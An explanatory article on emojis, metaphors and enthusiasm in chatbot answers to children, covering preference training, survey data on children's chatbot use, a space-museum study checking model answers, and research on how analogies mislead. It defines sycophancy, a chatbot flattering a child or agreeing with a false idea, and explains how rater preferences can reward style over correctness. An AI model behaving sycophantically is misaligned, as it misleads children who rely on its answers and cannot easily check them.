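# Emojis, metaphors and enthusiasm in chatbot answers to children, and whether they hide errors

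## How a chatbot comes to answer a child in a cheerful style

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text to predict the next words. When a child asks a chatbot about dinosaurs or the Moon, the answer often includes emojis, comparisons, exclamation marks and compliments. Some of these may help the child follow the explanation, but they can also make a wrong answer look like a good one. Researchers have studied both possibilities, though more often with adults, or by testing the models alone, than with children.

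### One answer and its parts

Suppose an eight-year-old types "Why is the sky blue?" and gets the following reply. It is invented, but the type is familiar.

> Wow, amazing question! 🌈 Sunlight looks white, but it is a mix of all the colours of the rainbow. Tiny bits of gas in the air scatter the blue light much more than the red light. It's like a pinball machine where the blue balls bounce all over the place and the red balls roll almost straight through! So blue light comes to your eyes from every part of the sky. You think like a real scientist! Want to know why sunsets are red?

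| Words in the answer | Part | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight is a mix of colours; air scatters blue more than red; blue light arrives from all over the sky | Factual claims | Correctness depends on these |
| The pinball machine | Explanatory comparison | Flourish, with a factual claim inside it |
| The rainbow emoji, the exclamation marks | Decoration | Flourish |
| "Wow, amazing question!" and "You think like a real scientist!" | Praise | Engagement padding, and mild sycophancy |
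| "Want to know why sunsets are red?" | Closing invitation | Engagement padding |

*Correctness* means that an answer's factual claims are true, including those made inside a comparison or a joke. The invented answer is correct. Air molecules scatter light in inverse proportion to the fourth power of its wavelength, so blue light at 450 nanometres scatters a little over four times as strongly as red light at 650. The answer omits that violet light scatters even more than blue, and that the sky doesn't look violet largely because sunlight contains less violet and human eyes are less sensitive to it. That omission seems fair for an eight-year-old, and it doesn't make any of the remaining sentences false.

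A *flourish* is a stylistic feature meant to make an explanation appealing or easier to follow. The emoji and the pinball machine are both flourishes, but only the pinball machine implies something about the world, which is that air scatters blue light far more than red. This is true. Comparing the air to a blue window would have been wrong, because a blue pane lets blue light through and stops most of the rest. A child who reasoned from the window would expect the setting sun, whose light crosses much more air, to look very blue, when it actually looks orange or red.

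*Engagement padding* is wording that adds no information and serves to please the reader or prolong the chat. The closing invitation is a borderline case because it explains nothing itself, but a child who accepts it may well learn something about sunsets. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by agreeing with their errors or flattering them. A single sentence can be sycophantic, but the tendency shows up properly only over many answers.

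An answer can have an error, flourish, sycophancy or padding without the others. "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea" is false but soberly worded. Without its praise and invitation, the sample answer would be correct, with flourish but no padding. If the child had suggested the sea theory and the chatbot had replied "Yes, that is right", the reply would have been sycophantic and wrong without using an emoji or exclamation mark. A dry, accurate paragraph that ends by offering more detail has padding but no flattery. Only measurement can show whether these features tend to occur together in real chatbots' answers.

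### Where the style comes from

The cheerful style comes partly from how the child writes. A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before, and in the books and web pages it was trained on, simple questions in simple words tend to appear near the kind of answer adults write for children. Short words, a misspelling or "I'm 8" will therefore tend to make the reply sound like those answers. A teenager who pastes in an exam question will probably get a drier answer.

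Instructions also shape the reply. The *operator*, meaning the company or organisation that builds a product on top of a model, can write instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. For a homework app, these might include "explain to an eight-year-old" and "be encouraging". A parent, a teacher or the child can type the same words. These instructions don't mention emojis or specify which details to drop, so the model fills the gap with whatever answers for children usually contain. More exact wording can leave less for the model to fill in. In an interview for *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI*, a report by the research network EU Kids Online (2026), a 15-year-old from Malta described a teacher who had shown the class how to word requests so that the answers came without extra information.

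Operators have an understandable reason to ask chatbots for lively answers. In *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), a summary of research by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, many of the children said they struggled to stay focused on longer texts or found them less interesting than visual and interactive media.

The remaining source is training, which affects answers even when nobody has asked for cheerfulness. A model that has only learned to predict text is awkward in conversation. It may respond to a question with five more, as if continuing a worksheet. So companies train it further, in part on *preference ratings*, in which a person or another model chooses the better of two answers. These ratings are also used to rank chatbots against each other. The usual procedure is roughly as follows.

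1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks one. The company collects a very large number of these choices.
2. The company trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts the choices.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. There is usually a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

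In a common version of the second step, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices.

No step in this procedure checks why the sky is blue. A rater who knows the physics can reject the sea theory, and the reward model then learns something about correctness. Otherwise, the rater has to rely on *surface cues*, visible features such as length, numbered steps, dates or tone that readers use to guess whether an answer is right. Researchers have since measured how much ratings favour some of these features.

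Even a weak preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot's style. Suppose raters shown two answers with the same facts pick the cheerful one 60 times in 100. In the formula above, the cheerful answer then scores only 0.4 points higher. But the third step trains the chatbot to raise its score, and the cheerful version scores higher nearly every time. Unless the penalty for drifting holds it back, the chatbot can end up cheerful in far more than 60% of its answers. The raters may not have thought about children at all, and those who did were mostly adults guessing what a child would like.

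Companies also train models on tasks where a program can check the result, such as arithmetic or computer code. Correctness influences training more directly on those tasks, but they give little guidance on whether an explanation of the sky should open with "Wow".

### How many children ask, and what for

About eight in 10 children in the UK now use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (24 November 2026). The survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. The exact figure is 81% of children who use the internet, and it counts those who had used a chatbot in the previous six months (Children of the Digital Age, *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework*, 2026). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies the 81% to ages 11 to 17, which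 looks like a mistake. Of the children who used chatbots, 82% did so weekly and 35% daily, according to a Bangla news report from bdnews24.com, *Teenagers now rely on AI chatbots to make decisions, survey says* (2026, title translated). In the same report, far more of these children used chatbots to ask questions and explore their interests (54%) or for schoolwork (53%) than for company or someone to talk to (9%).

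In a May 2026 research summary, Ofcom put AI use among 8- to 17-year-olds at 56%. That figure comes from separate, earlier research, so the difference between it and 81% does not measure growth.

For the rest of Europe the best source is EU Kids Online, which surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries between April and November 2025. Overall 72% had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, in the past month. Use rose steeply with age:

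| Age | Used generative AI in the past month |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | 45% |
| 11–12 | 62% |
| 13–14 | 78% |
| 15–16 | 86% |

The figure for the youngest group is probably too high. Czechia has 100% use in every age group in the data, which is hard to believe and may be an artefact of how the answers were recorded, and Czech children make up 502 of the 2,693 respondents aged 9 and 10. Use at that age also varies widely between countries, from 9% in Ireland to 70% in Italy among those with larger samples. Children's main motive was to do schoolwork faster and more easily, followed by making complicated ideas simpler, which is the purpose of a comparison like the pinball machine.

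American children also start using chatbots early. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a survey of 1,211 young people, reports that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media. Only 15% of the users aged 9 to 12 said that they enjoyed AI "a lot", which is surprising because chatbots seem designed to be fun. The institute suggests that children may treat AI as a tool, like a search engine. The Australian figures fit that reading. *Talking to machines*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that 91% of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion had done so for practical purposes such as information, learning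 or translation.

### Why a child is a special reader

An adult who reads that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea can catch the mistake by remembering that the sky is also blue over deserts, and may vaguely remember something about light from school. An eight-year-old has fewer facts to test the claim against and less practice in testing claims. The danger is *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. Adults run the same risk on subjects they don't know, but children are in that position more often.

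Surveys suggest that many children trust chatbots a good deal. Few of the children in Ofcom's May research questioned the accuracy of AI tools. Among AI users aged 13 to 17, 40% said they would trust a news article written by AI as much as one by a human, or more, while 43% would trust it less. That result concerns teenagers and news, so it is only indirect evidence of how younger children treat answers to science questions. EU Kids Online found children who considered generative AI more reliable than Wikipedia, which its researchers link to answers that arrive at once and seem made for the person asking. They think younger and less skilled children are especially likely to be influenced by these qualities, though they interviewed nobody under 13. More skilled children described checking answers against other sources.

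Firmino and Vosloo (2025) point out that on-screen disclaimers can be insufficient for children who are still developing their critical thinking, in *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, an interview published by the UN children's agency UNICEF. They are discussing companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, but a child's critical thinking is no more developed when reading a homework answer.

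There is also often no adult around to catch the error, although the evidence for this is indirect. Some parents in the EU Kids Online research were largely unaware of how their children used these tools, and children had more often learned about them from classmates and siblings than from parents. One 15-year-old in Norway asked her older siblings to help her study for exams, but they had no time, so they gave her a computer with a chatbot on it and told her to ask that. In the *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, 12% of the children who used chatbots said they talked to them because they had nobody else to talk to. The report also found that 35% said it felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among vulnerable children. A friendly tone might therefore work as a surface cue itself, if a child trusts the chatbot as they would a friend.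 Some experiments have tested how children judge the answers they get.

### Four questions about flourish

A cheerful style can introduce errors, because every comparison or joke adds a claim that could be false, and simplifying a sentence can remove the qualification that made it true. But a model might also write cheerfully without losing accuracy, and the only way to find out is to have someone check the facts.

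A cheerful style may help a child learn. The child may remember the comparison to a pinball machine long after forgetting the word "scatter". But the style may also introduce *seductive details*, the educational psychologists' term for interesting but irrelevant additions to a lesson, which may distract from the point.

A chatbot's style misleads readers about the quality of an answer if they rate a wrong answer more highly, or accept it more often, when it looks lively, friendly or well organised.

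If the account of training above is right, raters should prefer certain styles even when the answers are equal in substance. One way to check for this is *style control*, a statistical correction that estimates how much of a chatbot's rating comes from length and formatting.

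## Answers for eight-year-olds at a space museum

The most direct test of whether a livelier style brings errors comes from the National Space Centre, a museum in Leicester, England. In *Are Frontier Large Language Models Suitable for Q&A in Science Centres?*, Watson, Góes and colleagues (2024) studied whether chatbots could answer visitors' questions there. They asked three models the same questions twice, once with an instruction to educate an eight-year-old and once with an added request for creativity. Space experts from the museum then rated the answers.

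### How the study worked

The museum supplied 141 questions. Some came from polls of visitors, some from the list of questions its staff learn to answer, and some from events where adult enthusiasts asked experts questions. The researchers kept 12, three of each of four types.

| Type | What the type means | What the three questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | There is one accurate answer | The size of the Moon; the time a trip to space takes; whether the Earth is flat |
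| Open | A good answer can combine several facts | NASA's reasons for studying the ocean; the use of the golden disc on the Voyager 1 probe; why nobody has returned to the Moon |
| Divergent | The answer involves a prediction or an opinion | Whether people will ever live on Mars; whether space food is good; a favourite thing about space |
| Wildcard | There is no settled scientific answer | What space is and where its limits lie; daily life in space; the nature and origin of white holes |

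The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *standard* prompt asked for at most 50 words, aimed at educating an eight-year-old. The *creative* prompt added one sentence, which the paper gives in two versions. The description of the method has the model being told to be "creative and novel", but the appendix, above the answers, has "surprising and unexpected". The models probably received the appendix version, since the results section also quotes it. The difference matters because a model can be creative by making a good new comparison, whereas an easy way to be surprising is to say something false.

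Three models each answered twelve questions under two prompts, giving 72 answers. Five experts rated some of these, which the researchers had chosen because they varied between models. The experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how accurate it was, how clear it would be to an eight-year-old, how engaging it would be to one, how much it differed from what they would normally say, and how surprising it was.

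The experts didn't know which model had written an answer, but they did see the prompt, so they knew when a model had been told to be surprising. Expecting a gimmick may have made them harsher judges. Answers to the standard prompt also contained flourishes. GPT-4 compared the Voyager disc to a message in a bottle and life in orbit to camping, and Gemini ended one answer with "Cool, right?" The study therefore compares answers that have some flourish with answers that have more, and doesn't show how either kind would do against a very dry answer.

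### What the experts thought

The creative prompt generally made answers less accurate and less clear. Claude's accuracy score fell by 0.4 points, but its clarity score did not fall. GPT-4 and Gemini had larger drops in accuracy and some drop in clarity. With five raters and a small selection of answers, a drop the size of Claude's could easily depend on which answers the experts saw, but accuracy fell for all three models.

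In one of Gemini's answers, jokes replaced most of the useful facts. Its standard answer to whether people will ever live on Mars mentioned the cold, the thin air, the special suits and the work on growing food there. Its creative answer kept only the suit, describing explorers in "a giant bug suit" and a plan to build a pizza place first. The experts found this confusing and gave it a particularly low score for clarity.

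Claude did better, perhaps because it changed its answers less when asked to be surprising and so had fewer chances to say something false. Asked for a surprising and unexpected answer about why NASA studies the ocean, it said that oceans cover 71% of the Earth and that studying them helps us understand climate, weather and the origins of life. Apart from an exclamation mark, this is a conventional answer.

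The experts didn't consistently rate the more creative answers as more engaging. Watson and colleagues describe this result inconsistently, reporting in one place that engagement fell for GPT-4 and Gemini, and in another that the creative prompt failed to raise it for GPT-4 and Claude. No children took part, so these scores are adults' guesses about what an eight-year-old would enjoy.

The experts also rated surprising answers as less accurate. On its own, this is weak evidence that trying to surprise people causes errors because, as Watson and colleagues recognise, an expert who reads something false about the Moon will be surprised by the error. The comparison between the two prompts is better evidence, because the instruction came before the drop in accuracy.

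For the wildcard questions, however, the creative prompt slightly raised both accuracy and clarity. Watson and colleagues attribute this to the questions having no objectively valid answer. That explanation works reasonably well for the edge of space, which is partly a matter of definition, but many claims about life on a space station are either true or false. The answers in the appendix suggest another explanation: some of the standard answers were wrong.

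### Checking the answers

GPT-4's standard answer to "How big is the Moon?" is good. It gives the Moon's width as 2,159 miles and compares it to the United States from coast to coast, a comparison that NASA also uses. The creative answer asks the child to imagine 50 moons in a row stretching across the country. The Moon has a radius of about 1,740 km according to NASA, which makes it 3,480 km wide, and Nightskypix's *How Big is the Moon?* puts the average width of the United States at 4,500 km. The number of moons needed is therefore

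$$\frac{4500}{3480} \approx 1.3$$

Fifty moons in a row would be 174,000 km long, enough to go round the Earth more than four times. Nobody can tell from the answer where the 50 came from, but volume is a plausible source. The Earth is 12,742 km wide, so its volume is

$$\left(\frac{12742}{3480}\right)^3 \approx 49$$

times the Moon's. About 50 moons would fit inside the Earth if you melted them down to fill the gaps, and GPT-4 may have attached a real number to the wrong comparison. (The United States also has 50 states, which may be all there is to it.) The same answer goes on to describe the Moon as almost a quarter the size of the Earth. This is right if size means width, but it clashes with the 50 moons. If 50 moons spanned the United States, each would be 90 km wide, and an Earth four times as wide would barely stretch from London to Paris. An adult with a calculator can find that contradiction.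 An eight-year-old probably won't.

Claude's creative answer to the same question was that a moon made of cheese could make enough pizza to feed everyone on Earth for over a million years. This can be checked too, with some assumptions about lunch:

1. A ball with a radius of 1,740 km has a volume of about $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ cubic metres. At 1,100 kg per cubic metre, a typical density for hard cheese, it weighs about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ kg.
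2. If 8.2 billion people each eat one pizza a day with 200 g of cheese on it, they get through about $6 \times 10^{11}$ kg a year.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

So "over a million years" is true, but the figure is far too low to give a useful idea of the Moon's size. A ball of cheese a little over 100 km across would also last a million years, and the Moon is more than 30 times as wide as that. Claude used 27 of its 38 words on the cheese. Only the other 11, which gave the Moon's size as a quarter of the Earth's, answered the question.

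The standard answers also contain errors. Claude's puts the start of space "a few hundred miles" up. McDowell (2018), in *The Edge of Space*, reports proposals ranging from 30 km to 1.5 million km, but describes 100 km (62 miles) as the most widely accepted boundary and argues for 80 km (50 miles) himself. If space began 300 miles up, the International Space Station, at roughly 250, wouldn't be in it. Claude's creative answer puts the boundary too low, just a few miles above where planes fly. Airliners cruise about seven miles up, so the usual boundary is some 55 miles higher. Of the three models, only Gemini gave the usual figure of 100 km, in its standard answer.

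The most common mistake concerned gravity. In their standard answers about life in space, GPT-4 and Gemini both explained that astronauts float because there is no gravity. Claude put it down to "little gravity", which is hardly better. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so at the station's height of about 400 km, compared with the surface, it is

$$\left(\frac{6371}{6371 + 400}\right)^2 \approx 0.89$$

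or nearly 90% as strong. Astronauts float because they and the station are falling together, while moving sideways fast enough to keep missing the Earth. A child who believes that there is no gravity up there will find it hard to understand why the station goes round the Earth at all. The idea was already common among the museum's visitors, one of whom had asked why space doesn't have gravity like Earth.

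With the creative prompt, GPT-4 repeated the mistake, but Claude and Gemini didn't. They described astronauts floating like a butterfly and like a superhero, without saying why they float. Their livelier answers were more accurate only because they left out a false explanation. If the experts rated these answers, that could account for some of the improvement on wildcard questions.

Some other claims from the appendix are worth checking.

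| Model and prompt | Claim | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard | A rocket escapes the Earth's gravitational pull on its way to space | False for a spacecraft in orbit, which stays there because of that pull |
| GPT-4, standard | Space starts where the air is too thin to breathe | False. People can't survive for long above about 8 km, which is lower than airliners fly |
| Gemini, standard | Ships disappear hull first over the horizon instead of getting smaller | Half right. They do both |
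| Gemini, standard | Our Moon is the fifth biggest in the solar system | True |
| GPT-4, creative | Long ago, people sailed round the Earth to prove that it wasn't flat | False. Magellan's expedition, the first to get round, was looking for a route to the Spice Islands, and educated Europeans already knew that the Earth was round |
| Claude, creative | Tortillas won't float away | False. They float like anything else, but they make few crumbs |
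| Gemini, creative | NASA searches for aliens in oceans under the ice of distant moons | Doesn't answer the question, which was why NASA studies our own ocean |
| GPT-4, creative | The Voyager disc is like a treasure map and a hello note combined | A good comparison. The disc's cover really does have a map showing where the Sun is |

A wrong answer can look reliable even without a cheerful tone. Under the standard prompt, Claude answered that it takes 8 minutes and 42 seconds to reach space. A reader could easily take that precision as a sign of knowledge, but the time varies by rocket, and most rockets pass 100 km within a few minutes. Reaching orbit takes roughly eight or nine minutes. Answers under the standard prompt also include comparisons, such as GPT-4's description of black holes as cosmic vacuum cleaners, which wrongly suggests that they suck in everything around them.

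The answers about white holes show that a playful answer can still include a caveat. White holes are hypothetical objects that would let matter out and nothing in, and nobody has ever seen one. Claude's standard answer made this clear, but with words few eight-year-olds know, like "theoretical", "hypothesized" and "spacetime". Its creative answer was easier to read but described white holes as if they existed. GPT-4's creative answer compared a white hole to a magic bubble blower and also included the caveat "We're not sure if they exist". That answer was short, funny and correct, so the 50-word limit can't fully explain the errors in other answers.

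### Do newer models explain things at a child's level?

The museum study used only 12 questions and tested three models released in 2023 and 2024. Later tests are larger, but most focus more on whether an explanation suits its reader than on whether it is true.

*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's answers to 400 "why" questions, each explained at three levels: elementary school, high school and graduate school. Adults playing the role of teachers read each explanation and guessed its intended level. The majority guessed correctly only 50% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also collected explanations from websites, and the majority guessed the level of those correctly 79% of the time. The adults judged most of GPT-4's explanations to be at high-school level.

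The prompt told the models to leave out greetings and "ornamental words". GPT-4 tended to add phrases like "playing in the park" when it wrote for the elementary level, and the researchers wanted it to adapt the content rather than the decoration. The 50% therefore reflects what GPT-4 could do with most of the decoration removed. Such phrases might have helped the raters guess correctly, but they would not have made the explanations easier to understand.

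Joshi and colleagues also measured readability, including with the Flesch reading ease formula:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher readability scores mean easier text, and a score of about 90 suits an 11-year-old. GPT-4's explanations averaged 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduate school. They got harder with each level, but even the easiest were at about high-school level. Models from the Llama and Qwen families did slightly better for elementary school, at 61 and 58. A small DeepSeek model scored about 34 for both elementary and high school, so it barely adapted to the level.

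A formula like this can't detect errors. "The Moon is made of cheese" has six one-syllable words and scores 116, which makes it far easier to read than anything GPT-4 wrote. The human raters weren't checking facts either, and all of them were adults, including those who judged explanations as learners in a second experiment. *ELI-Why* shows that GPT-4's explanations for children were often too advanced, but not how often they were wrong.

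Real children in a Swedish classroom had the same problem. In *Children's Expectations, Engagement, and Evaluation of an LLM-enabled Spherical Visualization Platform* (Fälton, Strömstedt and colleagues, 2026), 33 pupils aged 9 and 10 talked to an OpenAI voice model from August 2025 connected to a globe-shaped screen. Many of their questions were about the biggest or furthest thing in the universe, or how far away something was, and the answers tended to involve enormous numbers. The model used comparisons to help, but the children still couldn't understand several answers because they mentioned light-years or chemical elements, or gave too much detail at once.

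Twenty of the 31 pupils who discussed the system afterwards called it easy to use, fun or exciting, while ten pointed out limitations such as difficult words, confusing answers or misunderstood questions. One remarked that the AI seemed "born yesterday". These children could clearly enjoy the conversation and still notice when it wasn't working. But a confusing answer is much easier to notice than a false one, and Fälton and colleagues didn't score the answers for accuracy. One child suggested a more "scientific" voice, which might be harder to understand but would "feel like it knows things", so that child would have taken difficult language as a sign that an answer was right.

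Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed (2025) come closer to testing accuracy in *EduAdapt*. They gave nine free, downloadable models science questions for different school grades and had three larger models score the written answers out of 10. The best model, Mistral Small, averaged 8.38 for grades 9 to 12 but only 6.22 for grades 1 and 2 (about ages six to eight). On multiple-choice questions, it got 86% right for both groups. Apparently it could recognise right answers about equally well for both groups, but had more trouble writing them for young children.

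Part of that gap may come from the test itself. The judges compared each answer with a reference answer, which another model had written from Wikipedia articles, and very few of those articles suit young children. Three human reviewers rated a sample of the questions and reference answers, giving 7.69 out of 10 to those for the youngest grades and 8.86 to those for the oldest. A model might lose points for disagreeing with a poor reference answer.

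The researchers also read 60 of the answers closely, and their findings resemble the museum's results. For grades 1 and 2, a Llama model wrote lively answers in suitable language, but they were often imprecise, with omissions and imaginative additions that made them wrong. Mistral Small's wording was simple and suitable, but its facts were weak. However, only 15 of the 60 answers were for this age group. The Llama model's answers for the oldest pupils were clear and well organised but full of invented explanations, so it also made errors when it wasn't writing for young children, though of a different kind.

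Answers in simple, sober wording can also be wrong. *LittleLearner* (2026) presents a model trained only on what American children learn up to fifth grade, at about age 11. It does acceptably on that material, describing gravity as the force that pulls everything down. On more advanced topics, its sentences are just as short and calm, but the content is wrong. It explains Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, as a cat with two faces, with no emoji or exclamation mark to warn the reader.

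The newest evidence comes from *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), which tested 13 models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. The models included GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, cheaper models from the three companies in the museum study. Each question had two versions, one with no sign that a child was asking and one that hinted at it. For example, the second version of "Why is the sky blue?" came from somebody who had looked up from the back seat on the way to school. In a third condition, the researchers used the first version and told the model that it was answering a child aged 7 to 11. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

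| What the model knew | Scores for harmless factual questions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| No sign of a child | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| A hint in the wording | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| The child's age range | 4.7 to 5.0 |

Newer models evidently adapt well when they have information about the user. But these scores average five qualities: safety, fit with the child's development, emotional support, moral guidance and setting boundaries. Misleading content should lower the safety score, but accuracy is not scored separately. Arif and colleagues also did not check the judge's scores directly against human experts' scores.

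The judge separately marked answers that contained factual errors. Across all ten topics in the test, including health, bullying and online safety, it marked 3.4% of answers when there was no sign of a child and 7.6% when the wording hinted at one. With 6,500 answers in each condition, that is an increase from about 220 to about 490. The answers given when the wording hinted at a child were also more suitable for children by the judge's other standards.

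The errors can't be attributed to the child-friendly style alone, because the hints also added a situation to each question, and sometimes a false belief. In one health question, a child has seen a video claiming that a whole cup of cough syrup cures a cold in five minutes, and wants to try it. That gives a model more to get wrong than the plain version, which only asks what happens if someone takes too much pain medicine. Factual errors were concentrated in the questions about physical health, while the models still explained correctly why the sky is blue.

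## Metaphors that explain and metaphors that mislead

Some of the worst errors in the museum answers were in comparisons, such as the 50 moons in a row across the United States, which simple arithmetic shows is wrong. Other misleading comparisons are harder to catch, because each sentence can sound reasonable while the child draws a false conclusion from the whole. Psychologists studied how this happens decades before chatbots, though mostly with students.

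### How an analogy teaches

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the standard account. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, treats an analogy as a map from a familiar system to an unfamiliar one. Take the comparison of an atom to the solar system. The learner pairs the Sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, then assumes that relations between the familiar parts also hold between their partners. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are parts of the familiar system, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are their partners, and $R$ is a relation such as "goes round", the step is

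$$R(b_1, b_2) \rightarrow R(t_1, t_2)$$

Planets go round the Sun, so electrons go round the nucleus. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow, because people mostly carry over relations between things and leave the properties of single things behind. They also prefer relations that help to explain something. The Sun being heavier than the planets helps to explain why they go round it, so that relation carries over. The Sun being hotter explains nothing about orbits, so it doesn't. (Physicists gave up the idea of electrons travelling in neat orbits in the 1920s, which makes this a slightly awkward model of a good analogy.)

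The analogy "an atom is like the solar system" doesn't show which relations between planets also hold for electrons. *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example: planets attract each other, so a student may conclude that electrons do too, when they actually repel each other. The student reaches this wrong conclusion by the same reasoning as the right ones, and can only catch it by already knowing something about electrons.

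### Electricity as water and as a crowd

People might say that electricity "flows" without using water to think about it. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) compared two common analogies for electricity to find out whether analogies change how people reason. In the water analogy, a battery is a raised tank, wires are pipes, and a resistor, which restricts the current, is a narrow stretch of pipe. In the crowd analogy, the current is a crowd hurrying down a corridor and a resistor is a gate.

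The test problems added a second battery or resistor to a simple circuit, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

| Added to the circuit | What happens to the current | Water | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second battery in series | Doubles | Stacked tanks double the height of the water, and so the pressure | Hard to picture |
| Second battery in parallel | Stays the same | Tanks side by side have the same height as one | Hard to picture |
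| Second resistor in series | Halves | Two narrow stretches slow the water more | Everyone has to get through two gates |
| Second resistor in parallel | Doubles | Easy to get wrong, as two obstacles seem worse than one | Two gates let through twice as many people |

In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics solved the problems and then reported how they had pictured electricity. Gentner and Gentner analysed the 15 who had used the same picture throughout: seven had pictured a fluid and eight had pictured moving objects. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did better on resistors. But the students had chosen their own pictures, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

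The second experiment dealt with that by teaching each of 18 students one picture, either a tank, a pump, or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. For current with parallel resistors, the mouse group gave acceptable answers 93% of the time and the two water groups 63%. However, "acceptable" answers included "the same as with one resistor", which is wrong. On a separate task where only "greater" counted, the mouse group scored 71%, the pump group 50% and the tank group 40%, but differences of that size could be chance in such small groups.

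The tank group got only 40% of the comparisons involving parallel batteries right, while the mouse group got 64%, even though the tank should have helped. Gentner and Gentner found that the tank group had answered only 35% of the questions about water correctly, and students can't apply a fact about water to batteries if they don't know it. A chatbot that uses a pinball machine to explain the sky to an eight-year-old runs the same risk, since many eight-year-olds have never played pinball.

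### When one comparison takes over

A good comparison can also mislead learners years later. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) describe misconceptions they found by questioning medical students. Teachers often compare blood vessels to household plumbing, which makes it easy to see why a narrow vessel resists the flow. But vessels stretch and the heart pumps in beats, and both affect how hard it is to push blood round the body. The students knew that vessels stretch, but they ignored the effects of stretching or explained them as changes in width, because width is what matters in a pipe.

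A failing heart gets bigger because it is failing, but some students who compared it to an overstretched balloon concluded that stretching had made it fail. Even a single word can suggest a false comparison. Doctors use "compliance" for the stretchiness of a blood vessel, but some students took it to mean that the vessel gives way, or obeys orders from the nerves.

Spiro and colleagues sort such misconceptions into eight types, without counting how many students held each. They report that warning students about a comparison's limits often fails, because students eventually forget the warning and remember only the comparison. They recommend adding more comparisons, each correcting the one before. For a muscle fibre, they start with a rowing crew, whose oars resemble the tiny arms that pull inside the fibre. But a crew rows in one direction, whereas a muscle shortens towards its middle, so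 they split the crew into two teams rowing towards each other. They then use a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull on it, to explain why the fibre can stretch only so far. Finally, they use a ship whose coxswain calls out which rowers should pull to explain that the arms don't all work at once.

This sounds sensible, but Spiro and colleagues had tried it only informally. They also don't object to simple comparisons for beginners, especially those who won't study the subject further. The rowing crew comparison alone is probably enough for an eight-year-old who asks how muscles work.

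### The black hole as a vacuum cleaner

In the appendix by Watson and colleagues, GPT-4 calls black holes cosmic vacuum cleaners in both its standard and its creative answers for the museum. Unlike a rocket emoji, this metaphor gives a child a way to reason about black holes, though about half of that reasoning is wrong.

| A vacuum cleaner | A black hole | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Dust that comes too close goes in | So does anything that crosses the event horizon, the boundary from inside which nothing can escape | Yes |
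| The pull is stronger close up | Gravity is stronger close up | Yes |
| Dust can't get out by itself | Even light can't get out | Yes, but nobody can empty the bag |
| A fan makes air rush in, carrying the dust | Gravity does the pulling, and needs no air | No |
| Switching it on creates a new pull | A star that becomes a black hole was already pulling on everything around it | No |
| Loose dust within reach ends up inside | Distant objects can orbit the black hole or fly past | No |

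A child who takes the comparison seriously will predict that if the Sun became a black hole of the same mass, it would suck in the Earth. The force between them is

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant, $M$ is the mass of the Sun, $m$ is the mass of the Earth and $r$ is the distance between their centres. The swap changes none of these, so the force stays the same and the Earth keeps circling at about 30 km a second. The black hole's event horizon would have a radius of

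$$\frac{2GM}{c^2} \approx 3 \text{ km}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The simple formula for the force fails near a black hole, and within about 9 km of the centre of this one, steady circular orbits become impossible. The Earth is 150 million km away.

NASA's *The Anatomy of Black Holes* explicitly rejects the vacuum cleaner metaphor and adds that if a black hole replaced the Sun, only the Earth's temperature would change. Life would still perish without the Sun's energy, as the European Southern Observatory points out in *Replacing the Sun with a black hole*. The child would therefore be right to expect a disaster, but wrong about its cause. The black hole would even trap fewer passing objects than the Sun does, according to Boyle's *Wouldn't a Black Hole "suck up" everything in the Universe?* It is a far smaller target, so a comet on course to hit the Sun would usually miss the black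 hole and swing away again.

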